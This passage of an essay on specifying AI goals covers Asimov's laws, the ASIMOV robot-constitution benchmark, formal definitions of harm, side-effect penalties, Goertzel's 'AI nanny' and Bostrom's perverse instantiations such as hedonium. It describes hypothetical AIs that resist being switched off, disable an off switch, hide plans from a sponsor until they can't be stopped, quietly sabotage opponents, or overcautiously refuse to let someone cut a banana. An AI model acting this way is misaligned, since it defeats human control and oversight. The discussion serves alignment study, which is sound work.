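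Asimov's defenders also point out that in the stories, engineers build the laws into the circuits of the robots' brains, so deeply that a robot would stop working before it could break the First Law. On this view, the English sentences only summarize a much more detailed design, so criticizing their wording is a mistake. This is fair to Asimov, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the laws. The detailed design would have to contain the definitions, weights and thresholds that the sentences leave out, and Asimov never had to write it.

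### Robot constitutions

Until recently, engineers couldn't even program the laws into a robot. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes roboticists who gave the reason in 2009: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Models that read English have changed this. Sermanet's team, most of them at Google DeepMind, puts a list of rules called a constitution at the start of the instructions to a model that understands text and images. Developers use similar documents to shape the behaviour of chatbots.

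The team built a test called the ASIMOV benchmark to compare constitutions. They used models to generate risky situations from everyday scenes, hospital injury reports and science fiction, and people judged which instructions were undesirable. In one example, a recycling robot is told to ignore a child who is watching it and crush the trash. The model being tested labels whether each instruction violates its constitution, and its score is how often it agrees with the human judges.

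In a second, adversarial run, the researchers told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still follow its constitution strictly. A constitution that relies on the model's own good sense should do badly in this run. All the scores below come from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal run | Adversarial run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
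| Three Laws after ten rounds of automatic amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best generated constitution, with 128 rules | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, because a model without a constitution had to answer a different, vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. Asimov's laws did better in the normal run than his critics might expect, coming within three points of a constitution about 800 times as long. That constitution was the best of 339 the team tried, so its score probably owes a little to luck. It did much better than the laws in the adversarial run. A reader with reversed values would still understand a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" in the same way, but may interpret "harm" differently.

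Even without an adversary, the effect of the Three Laws depends on the model given them. On questions drawn from hospital reports, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.6% with the laws and 89.7% with no constitution, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.0% with the laws and 90.6% with no constitution.

Automatic amendment was supposed to repair rules like Asimov's. A model looks for a case that breaks a rule, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats. For example, a robot that strictly obeyed the First Law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because it would have to cut the patient, so the amended law requires it to minimize harm instead. But the amended Three Laws scored lower than the originals after one, two, five and ten rounds. One possible reason is that the rules grew more general and wordy, which leaves the model more to interpret. Amendment did help some other constitutions, raising one with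 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. It also raised the score of a four-law version of Asimov's rules from 71.4% to 100% on a set of dangerous driving commands, but the set had only seven commands, so the difference was two.

Longer lists of rules cause mistakes of their own. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution included a rule to protect fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a perfect constitution doesn't exist and that a model has to apply its rules with common sense, so that it doesn't use up the universe to fill an order for paperclips. But the Golem Genie lacks common sense, so these results offer little reassurance about such a machine. The benchmark also tests how a model judges an instruction that somebody else has written, whereas a powerful optimizer would search for its own plans.

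Even a precisely worded instruction can fail if the robot misjudges what it sees, such as which box is heavier. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a second version of the benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average. Another test gave models exact physical limits, such as a robot that can't lift anything over 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke the stated limit.

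Hansen and Xu (2026) have since reported, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, that Google DeepMind's newer model follows safety instructions better than its predecessor, and that it halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. A new test, which Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Asking for help is a useful addition because none of the Three Laws tells a robot to do it. Google DeepMind still tells users, in its model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), not to rely on the model in healthcare, transport or any other setting where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone.

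## Would a machine told to prevent harm end up ruling people?

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure anyone, a rule the robot can obey by standing still. The law also forbids a robot to let anyone come to harm "through inaction", which requires it to watch people, predict what will hurt them and step in.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), Asimov considered removing the part of his First Law that forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Scientists at a research base work near radiation that is safe for short periods, and robots keep rushing in to pull them out. The company therefore builds a few robots without the inaction clause. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. The clause would require the robot to catch the weight, but it also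 keeps the scientists from doing their work.

### From protection to control

In this hypothetical example, a machine's only goal is to make injuries as rare as possible, and a man is deciding how to spend his Saturday. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Serious injuries per million outings |
|---|---|
| Rock climbing | 40 |
| Cycling | 20 |
| Walking | 10 |
| Reading at home | 2 |

If the man is equally likely to choose any of the four, his risk is the average, 18 in a million. If the machine chooses for him, his risk is 2 in a million. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so the machine does better by choosing for people unless they always pick the safest option. A lot of harm follows from what people choose to do, such as driving, drinking and climbing ladders, so the machine could prevent a lot of harm by taking over. The argument doesn't require people to be foolish,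 or most harm to come from their choices.

The man might order the machine to leave him alone, but under the Three Laws preventing harm takes priority over obeying orders. He might try to switch it off, but that would leave other people unprotected, so the machine has a reason to stop him. If he and his neighbours organize against it, it has a reason to watch them too. The machine would need a lot of power to do all this, since people could simply shut away a household robot that tried.

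The obvious objection is that losing your freedom is itself a harm. If the machine counted a day under orders as equal to 30 injuries per million, reading at home on command would score 32, and the machine would let the man choose. But his freedom would then depend entirely on that number, which the machine could lower by changing him so that he no longer minded taking orders.

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids follow a single directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They work without pay, and soon they run the town, do the driving and forbid anything risky. Their inventor tries to destroy them and fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, believing he only imagined inventing them. After seeing this, the main character assures the humanoids that he is happy too, and is left with nothing to do but fold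 his hands.

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), people hardly notice who is in charge. Four computers called the Machines manage the world's economy, and they have started making small mistakes. Calvin works out that the mistakes are deliberate, because they deprive the Machines' opponents of influence. The Machines have concluded that humanity would be worse off without them, and they are following an early form of the Zeroth Law. If damaging a person's career counts as harm, the First Law would forbid it, but the Zeroth Law allows it whenever humanity as a whole gains.

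The politician who hears this is horrified, but Calvin suggests it may be wonderful. She says people were always at the mercy of economic forces they didn't understand, and the Machines at least prevent wars. Her reply has some force against anyone who assumes that being ruled is worse than every alternative, but it depends on the Machines being right about what is good for humanity, which nobody in the story can check.

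### A climber and three rules

"Prevent harm" is only one way to word the objective. A designer could instead tell a machine not to cause harm, or to prevent only harm that people haven't consented to. Suppose a woman wants to climb a dangerous cliff and has a robot with her.

| Situation | "Do not cause harm" | "Prevent all harm" | "Prevent harm people have not consented to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the risks and starts to climb | Let her | Stop her | Let her |
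| A shop has sold her a damaged rope, and only the robot has noticed | May keep quiet | Stop her | Warn her |
| She asks the robot to carry her equipment | Unclear | Refuse | Carry it |
| She falls and lies injured | May leave her there | Rescue her | Depends on what she agreed to |

A robot told only not to cause harm could watch a person bleed without helping, while one told to prevent all harm would never let anyone leave the ground. A rule that lets people consent to risks comes closest to how we treat adults who box or ride motorcycles, and to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others.

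The consent rule also has problems. The climber agreed to the risk of falling, but she presumably didn't agree to be left lying injured afterwards, so the robot has to separate consent to a risk from consent to an injury. It also has to decide whether she can consent if she is drunk or fifteen years old. Her children haven't consented to losing their mother, and if the robot counts their grief as harm, it will stop the climb after all.

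Strong optimization makes this worse. A machine told to reduce unconsented harm could easily do so by persuading everyone to sign a form consenting to everything.

### Can mathematics say what harm is?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, ask whether Asimov's phrase about allowing humanity to come to harm means causing harm by inaction or merely failing to help. They start from the account of harm that philosophers accept most widely, that an action harms a woman if she would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a comparison to a chosen default action. If the outcome was *y*, the harm is

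*h* = Σ P(*y\** | what happened) · max(0, U(*y\**) − U(*y*))

where the sum runs over the outcomes *y\** that the default action might have produced, and U is the person's own utility function. The "max" means that only outcomes better than the real one add to the harm.

In their medical example, half of all patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. A machine that only counts deaths would rate the two drugs equally. But half of the patients killed by the second drug would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first drug's is zero.

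Some objectives score only what happens, and not what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, for every such objective there is some change in circumstances after which a machine pursuing it could choose a more harmful action with no gain for the person. The theorem doesn't show how common such changes are.

Their closest example to a mechanical nanny is about money. Alice has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant could multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant never makes the clever trade, and if it is risk-averse enough, it cancels her investment. It treats the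 market's ups and downs as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant, which ranks options by her expected return minus a multiple of the expected harm, never lowers her expected return.

That result depends on the default, which in this example is to leave Alice's investment alone. If the default were to cancel it, the same formula would favour the nanny.

| Default action | Harm of leaving the investment alone | Harm of cancelling it |
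|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $0 | about $51 |
| Cancel it | about $31 | $0 |

If the assistant had only these two options and the default was to cancel, it would cancel once it gave each dollar of harm a weight above about 0.65. Richens and colleagues accept that their definition leaves the choice of default to whoever uses it. They consider this an advantage, because ordinary talk about harm also relies on an unstated comparison.

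*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative could have led to a better one. A customer who doesn't tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects them. The paper usually measures wellbeing by the person's own preferences, but it allows exceptions. If a parent refuses a child ice cream, we might use the parent's view of what is good for the child. A machine that made the same exception for adults would put its own view of what is good for them ahead of their preferences.

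Beckers and colleagues' main example shows how much can depend on whether a machine asks first. A self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. He would have been hurt much more if the car had done nothing. The manufacturer can say that the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If alerting Bob counts as an option, and he is right about his driving, the car harmed him and the manufacturer's excuse fails. Beckers and colleagues show exactly what the two sides disagree about, without trying to settle the dispute.

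The two groups also disagree with each other, including about inaction. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier who is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the soldier dies. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer harmed him, because their test for causes allows us to assume that the first sniper would not have fired even if the officer had attempted a rescue. Richens and colleagues find no harm because the soldier would have died either way, and their answer seems more natural.

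*Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper to *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, measures how much harm an action does. Richens and colleagues object that its measure compares each outcome with the best that the agent could have achieved. By this measure, even the drug that never kills anybody counts as harmful, because some patients who died while taking it would have lived on the other drug. A machine that used this standard would count as harming people whenever it failed to do the best thing for them, so "do not cause harm" would come close to meaning "prevent all harm".

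### The robot that takes away the sushi

Similar trouble appears when designers want a machine to leave the world alone. In reinforcement learning, they can subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the world now and a baseline)

The number β sets how much side effects matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested several baselines in small simulated worlds. In one world, a restaurant conveyor belt carries sushi, which a hungry person eats if it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it touches the sushi. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks.

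| Baseline | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Saved the vase, collected the reward, then put the vase back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither |

These results depended partly on how the researchers measured distance. With the starting baseline, for example, the agent took the sushi under two measures that count how many possibilities it has closed off. A cruder measure gave the maximum penalty whatever the agent did, so the agent had no reason to interfere.

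Eating the sushi is an irreversible change, and the agent was penalized for such changes whether it or someone else made them. This gave it a reason to stop the diner, although nobody had told it to protect the sushi or control the diner. At a larger scale, such an agent might stop people from building houses or cutting down trees.

Comparing the world with what would have happened without the agent fixes this, but some versions of the penalty that used this baseline led an agent to disable its own off switch in a test. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) credits the idea of measuring an agent against its own inaction to Armstrong and Levinstein (2017).

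*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem an "interference incentive". An agent rewarded only for avoiding side effects has this incentive if it can score higher by departing from its default behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues prove that one design, which compares the agent with a copy that follows the default from the beginning, removes the incentive in any world without chance events.

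They also found a flaw in the baseline that did best in 2018. In their example, an agent leaves a house to go shopping, and if it doesn't close the door, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing more, so this baseline gives the agent no reason to go back and close it. They therefore recommend comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had followed its default from the beginning of the task. In 2018, however, that baseline had led the agent to put the vase back on the belt in most of the versions tested.

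The proof assumes a default, which somebody still has to choose. "Do nothing" is a bad default for a car on a winding road, because the car would crash. Armstrong and Levinstein's default, in which nobody ever switches the machine on, is clearer but hard to simulate.

### Building a nanny on purpose

The humanoids, the Machines and the sushi robot are meant as examples of failure, since nobody asked for a guardian that overrules people. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks people should consider building one deliberately. He expects a "Singularity", a runaway advance in technology driven by machines smarter than people, and doubts that anybody knows how to make it go well. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposes a machine that would keep the world under control in the meantime. It would be smarter than humans by about as much as humans are smarter than apes, and it would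 have access to worldwide surveillance and command a huge force of robots. It would also help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

He argues from five premises. First, nobody can stop technology from advancing. Second, as it advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill. Third, governments will become less able to keep watch. Fourth, a nanny is much easier to build than a machine that could reliably bring about a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent limit on technology would be undesirable, so the nanny should eventually give up control. He calls the idea odious but compares it to government, which he also dislikes and considers necessary.

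On the forum LessWrong, Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, summarized the proposal, and readers picked at its goals.

| Goal for the nanny | Readers' objection |
|---|---|
| Avoid anything a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance | It could present its plans attractively, or split a bad plan into harmless-looking pieces |
| Stay open to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals | They could also talk it into a worse reading |
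| Barely change its goals or its intelligence | The meaning of its goals could still drift as the world changes |
| Prevent technologies that threaten its work | The smarter AI that should replace it would be one |
| Hand over power to that AI within 200 years | Temporary measures tend to stay, like Britain's income tax, which Parliament has renewed every year since 1842 |

Goertzel's own writing gives the last objection some support. He says people could start the nanny again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems remain after the 200 years. His article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

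Goertzel admits that he can't specify the nanny's goals exactly and calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". His reply to the worry that somebody might discover a fatal flaw just after switching it on is "Oops." He is more confident that the nanny wouldn't grab resources for itself. He thinks the argument that any AI would do so applies to machines competing with rivals of similar strength, which the nanny wouldn't have. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares's version of the argument doesn't depend on rivals. A machine that nobody can resist has less to lose by expanding, as the paperclip example showed, so the nanny's dominance could make the problem worse.

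The best-known reply is in Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), a chapter on what might follow from human-level AI. According to a summary on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors LessWrong, they argued that programming a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI". This is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a machine that keeps human-friendly goals while making itself vastly more intelligent.

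Goertzel doubts that the nanny would be as hard to build as a Friendly AI, because he thinks the hard part is keeping goals stable while a machine rewrites itself, and the nanny would hardly rewrite itself at all. That would make it easier to build, but its goals would still have to be stated correctly. A nanny in control of the world's robots would need to know what counts as harm, consent and opposition, just as a Friendly AI would. Goertzel's reply is convincing only if stating the goals is easier than keeping them stable, and the nanny's own list of goals suggests that it isn't.

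Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, has suggested a narrower version of the nanny. A country or alliance would use specialized AI, for example in surveillance, to gain enough of an advantage to stop anybody from building a dangerous superintelligence. This AI would not be a general intelligence with its own goals. Nobody would have to write down what is good for people, since human operators would decide when to step in. But people would have to trust those operators, and critics had already raised the same concern about whoever built Goertzel's nanny. Goertzel answered that an open, international and democratic project would make a secret override less likely, and that rivals who suspected an override might torture the developers for the password.

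## Why not tell it to make people happy?

The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" keep people safe but miserable. To avoid that, a designer might make happiness the goal. People want safety largely to enjoy their lives, so happiness seems closer to what they want.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a series of such goals. Each one fixes a fault in the one before, but he finds a grotesque way to satisfy each of them.

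### From smiles to hedonium

The series begins with "make us smile". A programmer who chose that goal would probably be imagining a machine that tells good jokes. In his commentary for the IEET, Danaher points out that jokes take a lot of work, while paralysing everyone's face would produce smiles more quickly and make them permanent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes a similar mistake in people, who tend to maximize a proxy instead of the value it stands for once the proxy becomes the core objective.

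The programmer could ask for smiles but forbid direct interference with our facial muscles. The machine would then stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If the programmer banned that too, the machine could put a drug in the water. Each ban removes one method, but the machine's goal is still to produce smiles, which people can do while miserable.

"Make us happy" requires actual happiness, so a paralysed grin no longer counts. The goal is hard to program because, as Bostrom explains, happiness must ultimately be defined using things a computer has, such as mathematical operators and memory addresses. Even if somebody managed this, the machine would implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains, because the goal places no value on where the happiness comes from or on anything else a person might do.

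Testing might not reveal the problem. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do that only by being pleasant and doing useful things like answering questions and earning money. The sponsor grows happier as the AI grows more capable, until the AI is clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If the sponsor could still stop it, the AI might hide the idea until the sponsor no longer could.

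Even electrodes are inefficient, because a biological brain can hold only so much pleasure and needs a body to keep it alive. Bostrom thinks the machine would more plausibly "upload" our minds by simulating our brains in detail on a computer. It could give the simulated minds the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of their ecstasy and replay it forever on fast computers. A computer running a thousand times faster than a brain would play that minute 1.44 million times a day. This satisfies the goal only if the digital minds count as "us" and the millionth replay is as valuable as the first.

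A programmer could avoid the question of who counts as "us" by telling the machine to maximize the balance of pleasure over pain in the world, whoever feels it. Classical utilitarians hold that this is the right aim. But the machine would fill the universe with hedonium, which *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) defines as the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the machine would have no reason to keep humans or copies of them, and it would kill us and use the material. Bostrom expects it to leave out anything that pleasure doesn't require, such as memory, perception and language. It might also let many minds share most of their machinery.

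### What 1,000 units of resource would buy

A made-up example shows why the machine would end up with something so small. Suppose it has 1,000 units of resources and three ways to use them.

| What the machine makes | Cost of each | Pleasure score of each | Number | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing people | 10 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Sedated people | 2 | 8 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Minimal pleasure loops | 0.01 | 8 | 100,000 | 800,000 |

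The loops score 1,600 times as much as the flourishing people. Each loop scores only 1.6 times as much as a person, but the same resources support 1,000 times as many loops. Insisting that a full life is more pleasant than a sedated one therefore hardly helps. If a flourishing person scored 10 and a loop scored 1, the loops would still total 100,000 and the people 1,000.

The machine wouldn't make even a few flourishing people either, because each one would use up the resources for 1,000 loops. For each person, it would be giving up 8,000 points to gain 5.

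Nobody knows how many resources a minimal pleasure loop would need, or whether anyone could build one. But the argument requires only that some arrangement of matter produce more pleasure from the same resources than a flourishing human does. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce, so it would be a strange coincidence if those brains were also the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

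Scoring average happiness instead of the total removes the advantage of running many loops that each use few resources, because another 1,000 identical loops don't change the average. The machine would still sedate people, since that raises their score from 5 to 8. It could also raise the average by getting rid of anybody below it. Four people who score 9, 7, 5 and 3 have an average of 6. Removing the unhappiest person raises it to 7, and removing everyone but the happiest raises it to 9.

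Suppose the goal counts only the 100 people alive now. Sedating them raises total happiness from 500 to 800 and cuts the resources they need from 1,000 units to 200. The machine can then use the other 800 units for guards, backups and spare parts, which is infrastructure profusion again.

A better measure of a good life might help. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) points out that a paralysed grin would hardly satisfy psychologists' measures of well-being, such as PERMA, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. That is a fair criticism of Bostrom's examples, which mostly rely on a narrow idea of happiness. But the paper concedes that a machine could also satisfy a goal informed by psychology in a perverse way.

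If the machine adds up five scores, it can neglect the ones that are hard to raise. Relationships require other people, while positive emotion requires only an electrode. Rating each life by its lowest score would prevent that. The programmers would still have to define "meaning", and if they settled for the feeling that life is meaningful, the machine could induce that feeling. A reader in *Superintelligence 12* argued that if one part of a multi-part goal turns out to be impossible, the machine may carry out the rest and produce something badly unbalanced.

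### Pleasure signals and satisfied desires

A programmer might hope to get a firmer definition from neuroscience. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an emerging view among neuroscientists that pleasure is not itself a sensation. Small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations, so tasting chocolate and enjoying it involve separate brain activity.

A machine that maximized this gloss in humans could apply it to every sensation. People would then enjoy burning a hand as much as eating dinner, and would have no reason to pull the hand away. Or the machine could rebuild our brains so that the gloss went only to one easily arranged experience, such as lying motionless on the ground. The definition is precise and physical, but it doesn't specify what people take pleasure in.

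This definition also leaves out any mind without a human brain. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore consider a broader one, under which pleasure is anything that works as a reward signal, in a brain or in a computer. The machine could then fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal set to the highest number it can hold. Few people think a larger reward makes a reinforcement learning program happier, so the machine might achieve a perfect score without producing any pleasure.

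Perhaps the machine should give people what they want and ignore how they feel. Muehlhauser and Helm use a strict version of this goal, in which what a person desires must actually happen. If a father wants his son to be safe, false news that the son is safe doesn't satisfy that desire. The machine couldn't meet this goal with electrodes or pleasant illusions unless people desired them.

A machine told to satisfy our desires could change either the world or the desires. If two sisters both want to win the same race, it can satisfy at most one of them by changing the race, but it can satisfy both by rewiring them to want only to lie on the ground. One person's desires can conflict too. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would always rather have a different drink. For these reasons, Muehlhauser and Helm think the machine would probably satisfy more desires by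 rewiring us than by building a utopia that suits our current preferences. They quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned against a machine that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

One fix is to count only the desires people have today. Rewiring the sisters would then gain nothing, because their present desire to win the race would remain unsatisfied. This is an improvement, and most people also want not to be rewired. But it would hold everyone, including children, to whatever they happened to want on the day the machine started. People also have desires they would rather not have. Muehlhauser and Helm mention a woman who wants cake and wishes she didn't. Muehlhauser and Helm would rather use the desires people would have if they knew more and were closer to the people they wished to be, which is a kind of indirect normativity.

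### Wrong goal or wrong code?

These failures don't all have the same cause. Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) distinguishes philosophical failure from technical failure. In a philosophical failure, somebody tries to build the wrong thing, so even success would help nobody. In a technical failure, the code doesn't do what its programmer thinks it does, although the computer runs it exactly as written.

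Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is an AI whose programmer makes it establish communism, or any other favourite political system, because he believes it will make people happy. The programmer has already chosen the system, so the AI can't reconsider it if people turn out to be miserable. Yudkowsky's example of technical failure is Hibbard's machine, which learns to recognize happiness from faces and voices.

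We can sort the other cases by asking whether the result would have been good if the code had done exactly what its programmer believed it would do. If so, the failure is technical.

| What the programmer wants | What the code asks for | What the machine does | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More smiles | Smiles | Paralyses faces | Philosophical |
| Pleasant feelings | Pleasant feelings | Implants electrodes | Philosophical |
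| People who are content with the lives they lead | Pleasant feelings | Implants electrodes | Technical |
| Pleasure | Reward signals | Builds tiny minds that may feel nothing | Technical |
| Satisfied desires | Satisfied desires | Changes the desires | Philosophical |
| As much pleasure as possible | As much pleasure as possible | Makes hedonium | Philosophical, unless pleasure is all that matters |

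The electrodes appear twice because either mistake can lead to the same outcome. Yudkowsky says the categories are fuzzy and can overlap. He would class the communist AI as a philosophical failure caused by a lack of technical knowledge, since someone who understood decision theory would have specified the ends instead of the means.

In a reply printed with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a 2012 version of Yudkowsky's text, the philosopher Colin Allen compares the two warnings to the advice to "buy low, sell high", which is correct but of no practical help. It is true that a programmer can't work out what to write from either label, but the distinction does help identify what better science could fix. A perfect detector of pleasure would prevent the machine from mistaking reward signals for pleasure, but it would not prevent the machine from producing hedonium, and might make that easier.

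### Is our disgust a bias?

Hedonium is a failure only if something besides pleasure matters. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that something does, because we react badly to imagined worlds in which a machine has maximized pleasure. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar conclusion in 1974 from a thought experiment about an "experience machine". The machine gives you any experiences you like while you float in a tank, so you believe you are making friends or writing a great novel. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, because we want to do these things, not just feel as if we are doing them.

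Hedonium is a less clean test than Nozick's machine because the superintelligence kills everyone without their consent to make it, and people may be reacting to the killing. A fairer comparison would use two empty galaxies, one to be filled with pleasure loops and the other with flourishing people, so that nobody dies in either case. I guess most people would still prefer the second galaxy, but less strongly.

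Hedonistic utilitarianism still has defenders. Muehlhauser and Helm name Torbjörn Tännsjö, who published a defence of it in 1998. A hedonist can accept hedonium as a good outcome and treat our disgust at it as a bias.

One possible explanation for refusing to plug into Nozick's machine is a bias towards what we already have. Suppose you learn that you have spent your whole life inside the machine, and that outside it you are a bank clerk in a town you have never seen. You might well choose to stay, which suggests that refusing to plug in has as much to do with fear of change as with love of reality. But your reasons for staying would probably include your friends and children, even if the machine had invented them. If the clerk's life were slightly more pleasant than yours, a strict hedonist would have to tell you to leave. So this example weakens Nozick's claim that people value reality,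 but it doesn't show that they care only about pleasure.

A hedonist can also attribute the disgust to evolution, since ancestors who were content to lie still would have left few descendants. But evolution gave us our liking for pleasure too, so this explanation would discredit both. The hedonist may answer that we know pleasure is good directly, by feeling it. That is a good reason to think pleasure matters, but it doesn't show that nothing else does.

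Or perhaps we dislike the loop because we imagine being bored, when a mind without memory couldn't be bored. But Yudkowsky, whom Danaher quotes in the IEET commentary, imagines aliens who share almost all our values but are much less prone to boredom. They might spend most of their computing power replaying one peak experience, which he thinks would remove almost all the value from their future. A hedonist would say that the aliens simply lack a human quirk, and the example gives the hedonist no reason to think otherwise.

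Muehlhauser and Helm's own evidence complicates their appeal to disgust. In an experiment they describe, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photo. Most of the men didn't notice and readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One praised a woman's smile, though he had actually chosen a woman who looked solemn.

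If people know their own preferences that badly, their reaction to an imagined universe of pleasure loops is weak evidence about what is valuable. Hedonists have the same problem, because their claim that only pleasure is worth having also rests on somebody's judgement.

Disgust at hedonium is enough to show that "make people happy" would defeat its proposers' intentions, even if the disgust is a bias, because the proposers plainly didn't want to become hedonium. But critics who claim that hedonium would be a bad outcome need the disgust to be a guide to what is good, and a hedonist can reasonably dispute that.

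Even a convinced hedonist has reason to fear a technical failure. The machine takes every shortcut that its definition of pleasure allows, so a small error in the definition could leave a universe of loops that feel nothing. In the example above, the machine would record 800,000 when the true score was zero. Yet a hedonist who maximizes expected pleasure should still choose the loops over the flourishing people, who would score 500, if the chance that the loops feel anything is better than 1 in 1,600 (500 divided by 800,000). Such a hedonist could be 99.9% sure that the loops felt nothing and still replace everybody with them.

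The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have written that people who warn about AI do not hold that human extinction might be the ethically best outcome. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* replies that Bostrom comes very close to that view in *Superintelligence*. He suggests a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe becomes hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and we keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way. That would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, so a hedonist would give up only about one part in a hundred billion. A person might accept this out of kindness or doubt about hedonism, but a machine with the goal of maximizing pleasure would not, because the Milky Way could become hedonium too.

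## Did the smiley-face objection refute Hibbard's proposal?

The machines that implant electrodes or make hedonium are carrying out goals that somebody wrote down. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed instead in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that machines should learn from examples what a happy person looks and sounds like. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard disputed this for years, then gave up his proposal for a different reason.

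### Hibbard's plan

Hibbard rejected Asimov's laws because all laws are ambiguous, and he feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans, and proposed two steps:

1. Engineers build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Engineers "hard-wire" the result into a more intelligent machine as its reward, so that it scores well when people are happy and badly when they are unhappy.

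The intelligent machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and perhaps their health and wealth, and would treat those predictions as rewards.

Hibbard foresaw some of the failures that critics later described. He warned that using a single number, such as average happiness, might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He took as his model a mother who values each child and gives the most attention to those who need it.

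Hibbard then revised the plan. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email to Yudkowsky, he quotes a version he had published in 2004, in which the recognizer never stops learning. One set of processes learns to recognize people and their happiness, and is rewarded by the agreement of the people it currently recognizes. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded by human happiness as the recognizer judges it. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he also replaced immediate pleasure with long-term life satisfaction. Dead people would count as maximally unhappy, so the machine would gain nothing by killing anyone.

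### Where the smiley faces come from

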